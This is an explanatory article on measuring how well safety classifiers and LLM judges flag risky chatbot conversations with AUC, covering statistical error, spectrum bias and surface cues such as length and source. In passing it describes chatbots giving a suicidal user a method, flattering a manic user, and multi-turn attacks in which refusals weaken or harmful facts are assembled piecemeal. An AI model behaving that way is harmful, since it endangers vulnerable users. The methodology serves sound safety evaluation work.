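The AUC also doesn't depend on how conversations are ordered within each group, because it only compares high-risk conversations with low-risk ones. Suppose the chatbot gave a suicidal user a method in the conversation that scored 4, and was merely clumsy in the two that scored 10. The AUC would still be 0.90, but a team that reads the highest scores first would reach the worst conversation after all the other high-risk ones.

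The area under the ROC curve does not show why a classifier's scores separate high-risk from low-risk conversations. The classifier may have detected harm, or the high-risk conversations may have been longer. Because the area is computed from pairs of one high-risk and one low-risk conversation, it can also change when the conversations change, even if the classifier stays the same.

### How precise the estimate is

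An AUC from ten conversations is a rough estimate. To calculate its standard error, Hanley and McNeil write θ for the AUC and use the numbers of high-risk and low-risk cases, here n₁ and n₀:

SE² = (θ(1 − θ) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − θ²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − θ²)) / (n₁ × n₀)

Q₁ is the chance that two random high-risk cases both outrank a random low-risk case. Q₂ is the chance that a random high-risk case outranks two random low-risk cases. Researchers can estimate both from the data or use the approximations Q₁ = θ/(2 − θ) and Q₂ = 2θ²/(1 + θ). The approximations assume exponential score distributions, but Hanley and McNeil found that other distributions gave about the same standard error.

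With θ = 0.90, Q₁ is 0.818 and Q₂ is 0.853. For five cases in each group, SE² = (0.090 + 0.033 + 0.171)/25 = 0.0117, so the standard error is about 0.11.

The usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, would run from 0.69 to 1.11, but an AUC cannot exceed 1. Hanley and McNeil warn that estimates near 1 have a distribution with a longer tail towards 0.5, so a symmetric interval is misleading. The 25 pairs are also not independent, because each conversation appears in five of them. By the formula, they contain about as much information as eight independent pairs. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against intervals based on the normal distribution for any language-model evaluation with fewer than a few hundred data points.

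Other methods give slightly different standard errors. The *roctab* command in Stata, a widely used statistics package, offers the Hanley–McNeil formula but defaults to a method by DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson. That method uses how much each conversation's share of wins differs from the average, and gives 0.10 for the ten scores. When the AUC is exactly 1, the Hanley–McNeil approximation gives a standard error of zero, however small the set.

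Halving the standard error takes about four times as many conversations. At an AUC of 0.90, the standard error is about 0.05 with 20 conversations in each group, 0.03 with 50 and 0.016 with 200. Enlarging only one group helps much less. With five high-risk conversations, increasing the low-risk group to 500 reduces the standard error only from 0.11 to 0.09, because the estimate still depends on the same five high-risk conversations.

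Hanley and McNeil calculate that comparing two instruments with true AUCs of 0.825 and 0.90 requires 176 positive and 176 negative cases for each instrument to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. This assumes separate cases for each instrument. If both instruments score the same conversations, a paired analysis can detect the difference with fewer conversations.

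The formula accounts only for random variation in which conversations ended up in the set. Wrong labels and changes in the judge's scores between runs add further error.

### Several replies from one conversation

The standard error above also assumes that the cases are independent. Replies from the same conversation are not independent, because they share a user, a topic and a chatbot that may be continuing bad advice from earlier replies. If an instrument rates every reply, 200 replies from ten conversations contain much less information than 200 replies from 200 conversations.

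In the extreme case, all 20 replies in each conversation receive the same score. At an AUC of 0.90, treating the 100 high-risk and 100 low-risk replies as independent would then give a standard error of 0.023. The correct figure would be 0.11, almost five times as large, because each side has only five independent conversations. Real replies vary more than that, but the standard error can still be seriously underestimated. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for evaluating language models, cites work by Miller in which accounting for repeated sampling of the same test item more than tripled the standard errors.

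The common remedy is to resample whole conversations, a form of the bootstrap. The researcher draws conversations at random with replacement, keeping all the replies in each, until there are as many as in the original set. Some conversations appear more than once and others not at all. The researcher calculates the AUC for this new set and repeats the procedure a few thousand times. The middle 95% of these AUCs form the confidence interval.

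Medical researchers do this when one patient contributes several measurements. *Fallopian Tube Cytology for Exploratory Detection of Adnexal Malignancy* describes resampling patients 2,000 times and keeping each patient's observations together. *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation* tests a cluster bootstrap and a hierarchical bootstrap on repeated diagnostic tests of pigs. Both methods begin by resampling the animals. Obuchowski also developed a formula for clustered ROC data, and *ROC analysis of clustered data with R* provides code for it, with an example in which the clusters are patients and the cases are their arteries.

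The right unit to resample is whatever the cases share, which is not always a conversation. In a set like that of Weilnhammer and colleagues, a high-risk and a low-risk reply share an opening message, so that message is the natural unit, and a resample should include both replies or neither. If the judge scored each reply several times, those scores should also stay together. Resampling can't make up for a small number of units, and when the unit is a conversation, having more replies in each one doesn't increase that number.

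### Independence from prevalence and threshold

Defenders of the AUC value it because it does not depend on the choice of threshold or on how common high-risk cases are. Sensitivity depends only on the high-risk group and the false-positive rate depends only on the low-risk group, so changing the groups' relative sizes does not move the curve. If each low-risk conversation in the example appeared twice, there would be 50 pairs, with 44 wins and two ties, and the AUC would still be 0.90.

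In *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) used simulation to test whether AUC changes with the ratio of positive to negative cases. They created three classifiers of different quality and gave each 10,000 cases, with one positive case for every 1, 9 or 99 negative ones. Each classifier's typical AUC stayed the same across the three ratios, and so did the ranking of the classifiers.

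This is an advantage for curated sets, where researchers choose the mix of high-risk and low-risk conversations. About three quarters of the conversations in the set by Areias and colleagues were high-risk, a much larger share than in ordinary chatbot traffic. The AUC can still apply to a population where risk is rare, provided that its high-risk and low-risk cases each resemble those in the set. The simulation by Richardson and colleagues met that condition because they drew the scores from the same distributions each time.

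### Hand's objection about error costs

The best-known theoretical criticism of the AUC concerns its independence from the threshold. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, grants that the AUC is objective, in that different researchers will get the same value from the same data. But choosing a threshold implies a judgment about how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm. Suppose that, among conversations scoring close to the threshold, ten are harmless for each one that is risky. That threshold is the best choice if a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm.

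Hand showed that the AUC is equivalent to an average of the losses at all thresholds, with each threshold weighted in proportion to the number of cases the classifier scores near it. When each threshold minimizes the loss for a given weighting of false positives and false negatives, the average loss is proportional to 1 − AUC.

Two instruments spread their scores differently. One may give most conversations scores at which harmless ones outnumber risky ones ten to one, so its AUC mostly reflects its performance when a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. Another may give most conversations scores at which harmless and risky ones are about equally common, so its AUC mostly reflects its performance when the two errors are equally bad. But missing a suicidal user does the same harm whichever instrument misses them. Hand likens this to deciding who is taller by comparing one person's height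 in inches with another's in centimetres.

Hand proposed replacing the area under the curve with the H measure, which uses the same distribution for the relative severity of misses and false alarms with every instrument. The default distribution gives most weight to the two errors being about equally bad, a choice Hand concedes is partly arbitrary. Most people would consider a miss much worse than a false alarm for a suicide-risk flag, so researchers would need to follow Hand's other recommendation and supply their own distribution.

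Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011) replied in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance* that the inconsistency comes from assuming that users always pick the best threshold for their costs. They instead used the score of a randomly chosen case as the threshold and treated all cost ratios, expressed as proportions of the total, as equally likely. Expected loss then falls linearly as the AUC rises, and the cost distribution is the same for every instrument.

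The reply defends the AUC mathematically, but a safety team is unlikely to set its threshold from a randomly chosen conversation. More usefully, Flach and colleagues note at the outset that Hand's argument does not affect the AUC as the probability of ranking a random pair correctly, which is the only reading a known-groups test needs. Hand's objection still applies to the stronger claim that AUCs show which of two judges will cause less harm in practice.

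Hand also repeats an older warning that when ROC curves cross, one instrument can have the larger AUC even though another is better at almost every threshold anyone would use. Crossing is common. In a comparison by Provost and colleagues that Hand cites, only one of ten datasets had a classifier that was best across the whole curve.

### Precision–recall curves and rare cases

Other critics see the AUC's independence from prevalence as a weakness. They prefer a curve that plots precision (the share of flags that are correct) against recall, or sensitivity. Saito and Rehmsmeier argue for this using simulated data. At one point on the ROC curve, a classifier finds 500 of 1,000 positive cases and has a false-positive rate of 16%. With 1,000 negative cases, it raises 160 false alarms, and about three quarters of its flags are correct. With 10,000 negative cases, it raises 1,600 false alarms,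 and fewer than a quarter are correct. The precision–recall curve drops when the negative cases are added, but the ROC curve stays the same.

Their second example is a stronger argument against using the AUC to choose between classifiers. Two simulated classifiers both have an AUC of 0.8. The first spreads negative cases evenly over the whole scale, so many of them receive high scores. The second concentrates negative cases near the bottom, so almost all the highest scores belong to positive cases. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the distributions imply that the first classifier finds about 4% of positive cases and the second about 32%. A company that can review only a small fraction of its traffic would therefore have good reason to prefer the second, even though the two have the same AUC.

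The areas under the ROC and precision–recall curves can also rank real tools in opposite orders. Saito and Rehmsmeier retested programs that search for one kind of gene, using 111 positive and 13,444 negative candidates. RNAmicro had a higher area under the ROC curve than MiRFinder (0.886 against 0.772) but a lower area under the precision–recall curve (0.054 against 0.106).

In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that the ROC area and the precision–recall area differ in which mistakes they emphasise, and that the precision–recall area is not always the better measure when positive cases are rare. They found 424 papers claiming that it is, 167 of them without a citation for the claim.

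The AUC can also be calculated by using each high-risk conversation's score in turn as the threshold, averaging the false-positive rates at those thresholds, and subtracting the average from 1. In the ten-score example, the rates are 0, 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.3, with the tie counted as half, so the average is 0.1 and the AUC is 0.90. The precision–recall area uses the same false-positive rates but first divides each by the share of all conversations that score above the threshold. That share is small at the top of the scale, so false positives there count for more. Correcting the order of two neighbouring conversations therefore always raises the AUC by the same amount, but raises the precision–recall area more when the two have high scores.

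The better measure depends on the use. McDermott and colleagues recommend the precision–recall area when false alarms are expensive and only the highest-scoring cases will receive attention, as in choosing molecules for drug trials. They recommend the AUC when the main concern is missing positive cases that receive low scores, as in early cancer screening, and when comparing models before anyone knows how they will be used. By that reasoning, a tool that selects a few conversations for expert review and a tool that must not miss a suicidal user should be evaluated with different measures, even if risk is equally rare in both settings.

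McDermott and colleagues also raise a concern about fairness. They prove that, under certain conditions, the correction that most improves the area under the precision–recall curve is in the group where positive cases are more common. If one judge covered a crisis-support app and a homework app, selecting versions by this measure could favour improvements on the crisis app over those that would help the few students in danger. The proof assumes perfect calibration in the group where positive cases are rarer. The effect was clear in simulations with prevalences of 5% and 1%. It was mild overall on four real datasets, where groups differed less, and the results were mixed at the smallest differences.

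Papers still disagree about whether the AUC is misleading when positive cases are rare. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) calls it potentially deceptive when they are very rare, because a low false-positive rate can hide many false alarms. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects it for the narrower reason that the method it proposes must control the proportion of detections that are false. That is a good reason to measure this proportion directly, but the AUC remains a valid measure of ranking, and Van Calster and colleagues see no grounds for calling it misleading. They add that no AUC, however high, establishes that a model is useful, whether positive cases are rare or common.

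The precision–recall area is hard to compare across curated sets because a judge that scores at random has an expected area roughly equal to the share of positive cases. That would be about 0.75 on the conversations collected by Areias and colleagues, but only about 0.03 on the pooled labels in Microsoft's set. Richardson and colleagues tried subtracting this baseline or dividing by it, and found that neither made results from different mixtures comparable.

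They suggest measuring the area under only the left-hand part of the ROC curve, for example up to a false-positive rate of 10%. In their simulations, this partial AUC distinguished classifiers that differed at the top of the scale, and it did not change with prevalence. Van Calster and colleagues object that it can no longer be read simply as a share of pairs, and that no decision-making principle justifies the cut-off. A team that knows what false-positive rate it can handle can avoid this dispute by reporting sensitivity at that rate alongside the full AUC. For Saito and Rehmsmeier's two classifiers, it would report sensitivities of 4% and 32% alongside the shared AUC of 0.8.

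## Why extreme cases produce a high AUC

The same classifier can have a high AUC on one set of conversations and a mediocre one on another, because some pairs of high-risk and low-risk conversations are easier to rank than others. For example, a conversation in which a user describes a suicide plan is easy to rank above one in which a user asks for a soup recipe. Curated sets tend to contain many such pairs, since researchers choose or write conversations that clearly belong in one group. Medical researchers have studied this problem since the 1970s and later named it spectrum bias, which is the error in a test's estimated accuracy when the cases tested are easier or harder than those seen in use.

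### The clearly ill and the clearly healthy

Ransohoff and Feinstein described the problem in 1978, when they asked why many diagnostic tests, such as the carcinoembryonic antigen blood test for cancer, had been introduced with optimism but later proved worthless. They concluded that studies of these tests had often included too narrow a range of people with and without the disease.

Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, illustrate this with a pregnancy test used at an antenatal clinic. Nearly everyone there is either definitely pregnant or a friend or relative who probably isn't. The test would appear more accurate at the clinic than in the wider community, where some women are in the first weeks of pregnancy.

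Studies that recruit patients and controls separately have the same weakness. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021), the patients tend to be "the sickest of the sick" and the controls the "healthiest of the healthy". Severe illness is easier to detect, which raises sensitivity, and healthy controls seldom have other conditions that could cause a false positive, which raises specificity.

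Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated the effect with a disease defined by a cut-off on a continuous scale, such as blood sugar. They used two populations, each with 20% of people ill. In the first, the values formed a single hump with many people close to the cut-off, and the test had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%. In the second, the values formed two separate humps, as they might if a study took its patients from a hospital and its controls from the community. Sensitivity rose to 98% and specificity to 99% because few people were near the cut-off.

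These simulations also show why the AUC's independence from prevalence is less useful in practice than in theory. When a whole population becomes healthier, the remaining cases are milder on average, and the test misses more of them.

### How large the distortion is

Medical studies often measure the distortion with the diagnostic odds ratio (DOR). This is the odds of a positive result in someone with the disease, divided by the odds of a positive result in someone without it:

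DOR = [sensitivity / (1 − sensitivity)] ÷ [false-positive rate / (1 − false-positive rate)]

If a test has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 20%, the odds of a positive result are 4 among the ill and ¼ among the healthy, so the DOR is 16. A test that performs no better than chance has a DOR of 1.

In 1999, Lijmer and colleagues compared studies that had used different designs to evaluate the same tests, covering 218 test evaluations from 184 studies. Studies that compared patients to a separate control group had a diagnostic odds ratio (DOR) 3.0 times as high as studies of an ordinary clinical population (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5).

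Pavlou and colleagues describe this as a threefold overestimate of "diagnostic performance", but it was the diagnostic odds ratio (DOR) that tripled, not accuracy. Tripling the DOR in the example from 16 to 48 raises sensitivity and specificity from 80% to 87%, if both rise equally. The ends of the confidence interval correspond to 85% and 89%. If the scores in both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, the AUC rises from 0.88 to 0.95. That is still a large error for anyone choosing a test, since a true error rate of 20% appears to be 13%.

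Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006) repeated the analysis with 487 studies from 31 meta-analyses, none of which Lijmer and colleagues had used. The DOR was 4.9 times as high in studies of severe cases and healthy controls as in studies of ordinary clinical groups, but the confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 37.3. Only five studies, from two meta-analyses, had compared severe cases with healthy controls. The inflation was large for a laboratory test for certain bacterial infections and much smaller for a questionnaire about alcohol abuse. For other designs with separate cases and controls, the ratio was 1.1, with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.4.

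The later analysis therefore neither confirms nor contradicts a threefold inflation. Its intervals are wider partly because its statistical model let the effect vary between tests, an approach Rutjes and colleagues consider more appropriate. The contrast between 4.9 and 1.1 suggests that how extreme the cases are matters more than the use of two groups, but the data are too limited to establish this.

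Some analyses find little sign of inflation. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis*, a meta-analysis from 2026, found much the same accuracy after removing four studies that had recruited controls with no suspected tuberculosis. But the diagnostic odds ratio from the five remaining studies had a confidence interval from 69 to 1,130, so the analysis could have missed a threefold change.

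Tseng, Shelly-Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Spectrum bias in algorithms derived by artificial intelligence*, measured the effect on AUC. They trained a neural network to recognise severe aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, from electrocardiograms. The network's AUC was 0.91 on patients who had either severe stenosis or none, but 0.86 on the full range of patients. With the threshold unchanged, its sensitivity fell only from 84% to 83%, but its false-positive rate rose from 16% to 27%.

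Tseng and colleagues call the effect modest. One reason it wasn't larger is that only about 9% of the patients had mild or moderate stenosis. Even if the network had done no better than chance at telling severe cases from these, its AUC would have fallen only to about 0.87. The actual AUC was slightly lower, so the first set was probably easier in some other way too. The researchers had also excluded patients with several other valve diseases from that set.

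A second network, trained on the full range of patients, had an AUC of about 0.88 on both sets. The easy set therefore inflated the AUC of the network trained only on clear cases, but had little effect on the AUC of the one also trained on mild cases. A conversation classifier trained on blatant examples and tested on similar ones is like the first network, so its AUC may be inflated too.

### One instrument, four severity levels

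A simple model shows how much the AUC can change while the instrument stays the same. Suppose conversations have four severity levels, one unit apart, and the top two count as high-risk. The instrument's score is the true level plus normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 1.

When the instrument scores two conversations whose levels differ by d, the difference between the scores averages d. Both scores contain error, so the standard deviation of the difference is √(1² + 1²) = √2. The AUC is the chance that this difference is above zero:

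AUC = Φ(d/√2)

Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which gives the share of a normal distribution below a given number of standard deviations from its mean. For level 4 against level 1, d is 3 and the AUC is Φ(2.12) = 0.98.

| High-risk conversations | Low-risk conversations | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Level 4 | Level 1 | 0.98 |
| Level 4 | Level 2 | 0.92 |
| Level 3 | Level 1 | 0.92 |
| Level 3 | Level 2 | 0.76 |
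| Levels 3 and 4 equally | Levels 1 and 2 equally | 0.90 |

The last figure is the average of the four above it. Two researchers could both calculate the AUC correctly and still disagree, because the classifier would look excellent on a test set built from levels 1 and 4 and fairly weak on one built from levels 2 and 3.

Which figure comes closest to performance in use depends on which conversations the instrument receives. In ordinary chatbot traffic, most low-risk conversations have nothing to do with danger. Suppose that 95% of them are at level 1 and 5% at level 2, while 80% of the high-risk ones are at level 3 and 20% at level 4. The AUC is then 0.93, not far below the result on the extremes. But if the instrument gives a second opinion after a keyword filter has removed most of the ordinary chat, so that 80% of the remaining low-risk conversations are at level 2, the AUC drops to 0.82.

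The model assumes that the instrument responds equally to every step in severity, which a real one may not do. For example, a judge that reacts only to explicit content might give level 4 conversations high scores but fail to separate the other three levels. It could also reach an AUC of 0.98 on level 4 against level 1, but it would score 0.50 on level 3 against level 2 and about 0.74 on the equal mixture of all four levels. Testing only the extremes cannot distinguish this judge from the instrument in the table, but testing graded levels of severity could. The judge tested by Weilnhammer and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.98 on replies written to score 1 or 10, which leaves the same uncertainty about how it responds to severity between those extremes.

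### What borderline conversations look like

A borderline high-risk conversation may contain a veiled disclosure. For example, a woman might ask a chatbot how to transfer her phone contract to her sister, then ask whether an old dog can settle with a new owner, and thank the chatbot for keeping her company this year. She never mentions death or sadness. Any one of these messages could come from somebody moving abroad, so a reader would have to consider them together to become worried.

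A low-risk conversation can be about a frightening topic. A man writes that his brother killed himself ten years ago and asks for help with a speech for a charity walk. He describes the death plainly so that the audience will understand it. He is sleeping well and looking forward to the event. His conversation contains far more alarming words than the woman's, so a classifier that relies on vocabulary would wrongly rank his as higher risk.

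Chatbot replies can be borderline too. The chatbot in the earlier example might tell the sleepless man to wait until morning before moving his savings, but add that his idea sounds brilliant. The caution is useful, but the praise may feed his mania. By contrast, a chatbot that asks a despairing user, "Are you thinking about killing yourself?" is replying well, although its language is blunt.

Errors are probably most frequent in conversations near a threshold, because a small mistake is enough to put them on the wrong side. Usher-Smith and colleagues argue that when an illness is a matter of degree and a medical test measures it imperfectly, people close to the cut-off are the most likely to be misclassified. In the four-level model, a threshold halfway between levels 2 and 3 misclassifies 31% of the conversations at those two levels, but only 7% of those at levels 1 and 4. If every level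 has the same number of conversations, more than four in five errors occur at levels 2 and 3.

The level with the highest error rate may not produce the most errors. If 95% of low-risk conversations are at level 1, the model predicts that about four in five false alarms will come from that level, because it has so many conversations. Real instruments may do better, since a judge is unlikely to give a soup recipe a high score. Missed cases are more concentrated where the error rate is high. If 80% of high-risk conversations are at level 3, about 95% of the misses come from that level. A test set without veiled disclosures therefore leaves out the conversations in which the instrument is most likely to miss someone at risk.

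Researchers who keep only conversations on which every psychologist agrees, or who choose cases by hand, can remove borderline cases without intending to build an extreme set. Pavlou and colleagues compare studies of ultrasound for blood clots in the leg. A study that enrolled every eligible patient in turn found a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 89%. Studies that did not enrol patients this way reported a sensitivity of 100% and specificities from 92% to 100%, possibly because they had left out complicated patients or ambiguous scans. Differences between the people who performed the scans could also have contributed. Across the many tests that Rutjes and colleagues examined, failing to enrol patients consecutively was associated with a diagnostic odds ratio (DOR) 1.5 times as high (interval 1.0 to 2.1).

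Leaving out unreadable results also raises the AUC. Pavlou and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of heart scans in which some blood vessels were too obscured to assess. Counting every unreadable scan as an error gave an AUC of 0.93, while other ways of handling them gave between 0.96 and 0.99. Dropping the transcripts that a conversation judge refused to rate would be equivalent, and those transcripts may well be among the hardest.

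### Why researchers still start with extremes

Two-group designs make rare conditions practical to study. If one conversation in a thousand is high-risk, researchers would have to read about 100,000 randomly chosen conversations to find 100 high-risk ones. Writing or selecting 100 takes far less work, and the team reads far fewer private conversations. Pavlou and colleagues note that medical AI developers typically begin with separate cases and controls, also for convenience.

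If the labels are correct, a poor result on extreme cases can also be enough to reject a classifier, without collecting subtle cases. Suppose a classifier has an AUC of only 0.70 on level 4 against level 1. If it responds evenly to severity, its AUC for neighbouring levels is about 0.57, barely better than guessing.

In *Case-control and two-gate designs in diagnostic accuracy studies*, Rutjes (2005) accepts that spectrum effects may be an advantage in the early investigation of a test. But a study of the test's overall clinical performance should resemble the setting in which doctors will use the test.

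*Liquid Biopsy and Nonendoscopic Biomarkers for Precision Early Detection of Esophageal Cancer* (Han and Liu, 2026) reviews tests that could find cancer of the gullet before symptoms appear. Many have high AUCs in patients already diagnosed with the cancer. These patients are the easiest to detect because larger tumours release more DNA into the blood. One blood test found 85.5% of cancers overall, but 77% at stage I and 56% at stage 0, the earliest. Han and Liu conclude that AUCs from such groups are "diagnostic-development estimates, not expected screening performance". Similarly, an AUC from extreme conversations would be used to decide whether a safety classifier deserves further testing.

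A study can compare two separately sampled groups and still measure accuracy well. Biesheuvel, Vergouwe and colleagues (2008), in *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research*, started with 1,295 consecutive patients whose doctors suspected a blood clot in the leg. They kept all 289 who had one and repeatedly drew random controls from the other 1,006. After they weighted the controls to restore their true share, the samples gave nearly the same accuracy on average as the full group. In both, for example, 30% of positive results on a common blood test were correct. The controls had painful or swollen legs, and a doctor might reasonably have suspected a clot, so they were as hard to tell apart from the patients with clots as they would be in practice.

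A safety team could likewise draw its high-risk and low-risk conversations from the traffic that its instrument will monitor, but it would save less than a medical study does. Biesheuvel and colleagues needed the definitive ultrasound result for every patient before they could sample, and their design saved money only on the test under evaluation. With conversations, that test is a judge that is cheap to run, while the expensive step is having experts establish which conversations are truly high-risk.

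## When length, wording or source gives the answer away

The high-risk and low-risk conversations in a curated set may differ in ways unrelated to risk. One group may be longer, repeat certain phrases or come from a different website. A classifier that responds to such a difference can reach a high AUC on that set without measuring risk, and it may fail on conversations where the difference is absent or reversed.

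### One turn or three

CoSafe, a public collection of 1,800 conversations with language models, is an extreme case. Mishra and colleagues used it to test a score for risk that builds up over several turns. All 750 positive conversations, in which the risk grows gradually, have three user turns, while all 1,050 negative ones have one. Counting user turns therefore gives an AUC of 1.0.

Mishra and colleagues tested a score that adds up three signals: how far the conversation has moved from its opening topic, how much the chatbot has disclosed about named people and organisations, and whether its refusals are becoming rarer. The score reached an AUC of 0.9999 on CoSafe. The researchers then compared the same 750 positive conversations with 132 ordinary three-user-turn conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of chats shared online. The AUC fell to 0.083, meaning the ordinary chats nearly always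 scored higher than the risky ones. People who are just chatting tend to change the subject, which raises the score. This had not affected the CoSafe result because a conversation with one turn has almost no room to move away from its opening topic.

Another problem with CoSafe as a test of risk is that many of its negative conversations are openly harmful requests. They count as negative only because the risk did not build up gradually. GPT-4o-mini, which judged the full transcripts, reached an AUC of only 0.659, possibly because it correctly gave many of the negative conversations high scores too. Counting turns gives a higher AUC on this set than GPT-4o-mini's reading of the conversations does.

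In *PSYCHOPASS*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) found that the AUC fell from 0.991 to between 0.65 and 0.70 when they compared conversations of equal length. They recommend reporting both figures.

### Sessions matched on length and topic

To replace CoSafe as their main test, Mishra and colleagues built CRA-Bench, the set of 600 matched pairs mentioned earlier. All 1,200 sessions have the same number of user turns, so counting turns gives an AUC of about 0.5. The set covers three types of risk:

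- fragmentation, where several acceptable answers are harmful in combination
- conditioning, where the chatbot's refusals weaken over the session
- aggregation, where harmless facts about a person become sensitive when put together

The table gives AUCs for the simple score and for a trained classifier. The classifier is a small neural network that reads the three signals and a few other features turn by turn. The first three rows come from 240 test sessions, and the last comes from all 400 sessions of the type left out.

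| Instrument and test | All types | Fragmentation | Conditioning | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple score | 0.598 | 0.985 | 1.000 | 0.159 |
| Trained classifier | 0.993 | 0.959 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Trained classifier, paraphrased set | 0.829 | 0.417 | 0.895 | 0.867 |
| Trained classifier, type left out of training | – | 0.447 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

The simple score was almost perfect on two types of session and badly wrong on the third. Its overall AUC of 0.598, slightly better than chance, hides this partly because it also compares risky sessions of one type with harmless sessions of another. With three types of equal size, only a third of the pairs are of the same type. The score's AUCs within the three types average 0.715, so it must have ranked only about 54% of the mixed pairs correctly for the overall AUC to be 0.598.

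On aggregation, the simple score usually ranked the harmless session above the risky one. The risky sessions are about invented people, while the harmless ones are about famous people such as Marie Curie and Alan Turing. The name-detection software found more names in the harmless sessions. Since one of the three signals depends on what the chatbot discloses about named people, Mishra and colleagues conclude that the extra names raised the harmless sessions' scores.

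Their other results fit this explanation poorly. Removing the signal that depends on names lowered the AUC for aggregation further, from 0.159 to 0.000, while removing the signal for changes of topic instead raised it to 0.678. The harmless sessions therefore seem to have scored higher mainly because they moved further from their opening topic. On either explanation, the score reflected how the researchers had written the two groups, even though they had matched the groups on length and subject.

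The trained classifier did well on all three types, but its training and test sessions shared much of their wording. Mishra and colleagues had built every session from 75 short templates, and the most common user message appeared 200 times. They asked GPT-4o-mini for eight paraphrases of each template, rebuilt the set from the larger pool, and retrained and retested the classifier. Its AUC dropped from 0.993 to 0.829. On fragmentation it dropped from 0.959 to 0.417, which is worse than guessing.

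They attribute the drop to memorised wording, which is probably mostly right. But a version of the classifier trained without a penalty for relying on length improved from 0.881 to 0.931 on the paraphrased set, so some of the change may come from the training itself. The training and test sessions also drew on the same pool of paraphrases, so 0.829 may still be too high for wording outside that pool. GPT-4o-mini, which was not trained on the set and so could not have memorised its templates, scored 1.000 on both versions.

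The last row of the table comes from a harder test on the original wording, in which the researchers trained the classifier on two types of risk and tested it on the third. It recognised conditioning perfectly, since one of its signals directly measures whether refusals are becoming rarer. On fragmentation it did slightly worse than guessing. On aggregation its AUC was 0.000, which means every harmless session scored above every risky one, whereas a classifier that had found nothing useful would have scored around 0.5. The classifier had found a feature that separated the two groups completely, but from the other two types it had learned to associate that feature with the wrong group.

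Mishra and colleagues added two more types of risk to the paraphrased set, so that the classifier could train on four types and be tested on the fifth. This raised its average AUC on the original three types, each left out in turn, from 0.38 to 0.59. But its AUC stayed below 0.5 on fragmentation and aggregation, so a team could not assume that the classifier would detect a type of risk missing from its training data.

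### Telltale phrasing and recognisable sources

Paraphrasing can also show which part of the wording an instrument relies on. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations instead of its text. When the test and training requests came from the same datasets, the probes told harmful requests from harmless ones with more than 98% accuracy. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, was 84% to 100% accurate, and usually above 95%.

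Similar accuracy doesn't prove that the probes relied on the same phrases, so Wang and colleagues tested this directly. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length. The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these requests correctly, so they still flagged most of them. When GPT-4o rephrased some of the harmless versions without changing their meaning, accuracy rose to 83% to 100%, so the phrasing must have caused most of the false alarms. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of a separate group of harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to "kill" a Python process (stop a running program).

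A prompt's source can give its label away even when phrasing varies. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combined 18 datasets of prompts to train probes that detect malicious ones. Six contained only malicious prompts and five contained only harmless ones, so identifying any of those eleven datasets would be enough to determine the label. A classifier trained to recognise all 18 datasets identified the correct one 96.6% of the time.

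Fomin's probe had an AUC of 0.996 when every dataset contributed prompts to both training and testing, and 0.912 when Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested the probe on it. The gap does not measure how much the probe relied on source, because an unfamiliar dataset may also contain unfamiliar kinds of malicious prompt. When Fomin removed 14 features whose usefulness depended on particular datasets, the AUC changed by only 0.1 percentage points, apparently because other features carried the same information. The 0.912 is still the better estimate of how well the probe would do on prompts from a new source.

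Removing one cue can introduce another. When Mishra and colleagues compared CoSafe's risky conversations with three-turn chats from ShareGPT, they removed the difference in length, but the two groups now came from different sources. They had also excluded ShareGPT chats that contained unsafe keywords, so a list of those keywords might have helped to tell the groups apart. A later test set of theirs again takes its risky conversations from CoSafe and its harmless ones from ShareGPT. The classifier was trained only on CRA-Bench, so it could not have learned what CoSafe or ShareGPT looks like, but its AUC of 0.919 on this test set may still reflect differences between testers trying to provoke a chatbot and people using one normally.

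### Checking a set for surface cues

Before running the instrument, researchers can check for surface cues by scoring the conversations with methods that don't measure risk. Length is the easiest cue to check, but it needs more than one measure. Every CRA-Bench session has the same number of user turns, but the messages or replies could still be longer in one group. Counting the user's and the chatbot's words separately would reveal this. An AUC of 0.2 for length is as much of a warning as 0.8, because an instrument might score short conversations as risky.

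A length baseline also shows how much an instrument adds. Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, had people compare voice calls about booking or changing a flight and say which call had gone better. Always choosing the shorter call matched people's choices 65.0% of the time on whether the agent had completed the task, and 60.4% on how human the agent sounded. The researchers tried nine combinations of judge model and input. None beat the baseline on task completion, where the best judge's 64.7% would have looked like modest success without that comparison. Only one beat it on sounding human. Individual raters matched the other raters' choices 84.2% and 86.7% of the time, respectively, so the calls differed in ways people could recognise. The judges were fairly small open models, and stronger ones might do better.

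To test wording, researchers can train a simple word-count classifier on part of the set and use it to score the rest. Both members of a matched pair should go into the same part, and so should all paraphrases of one template. Otherwise the classifier may score well by matching sentences from its training data, and its AUC will not show how well individual words predict the group. To test source, researchers can calculate what share of each source's conversations are high-risk in one half of the set, then use that share to score conversations from the same source in the other half. If each source contains only one group, the AUC will be 1.0.

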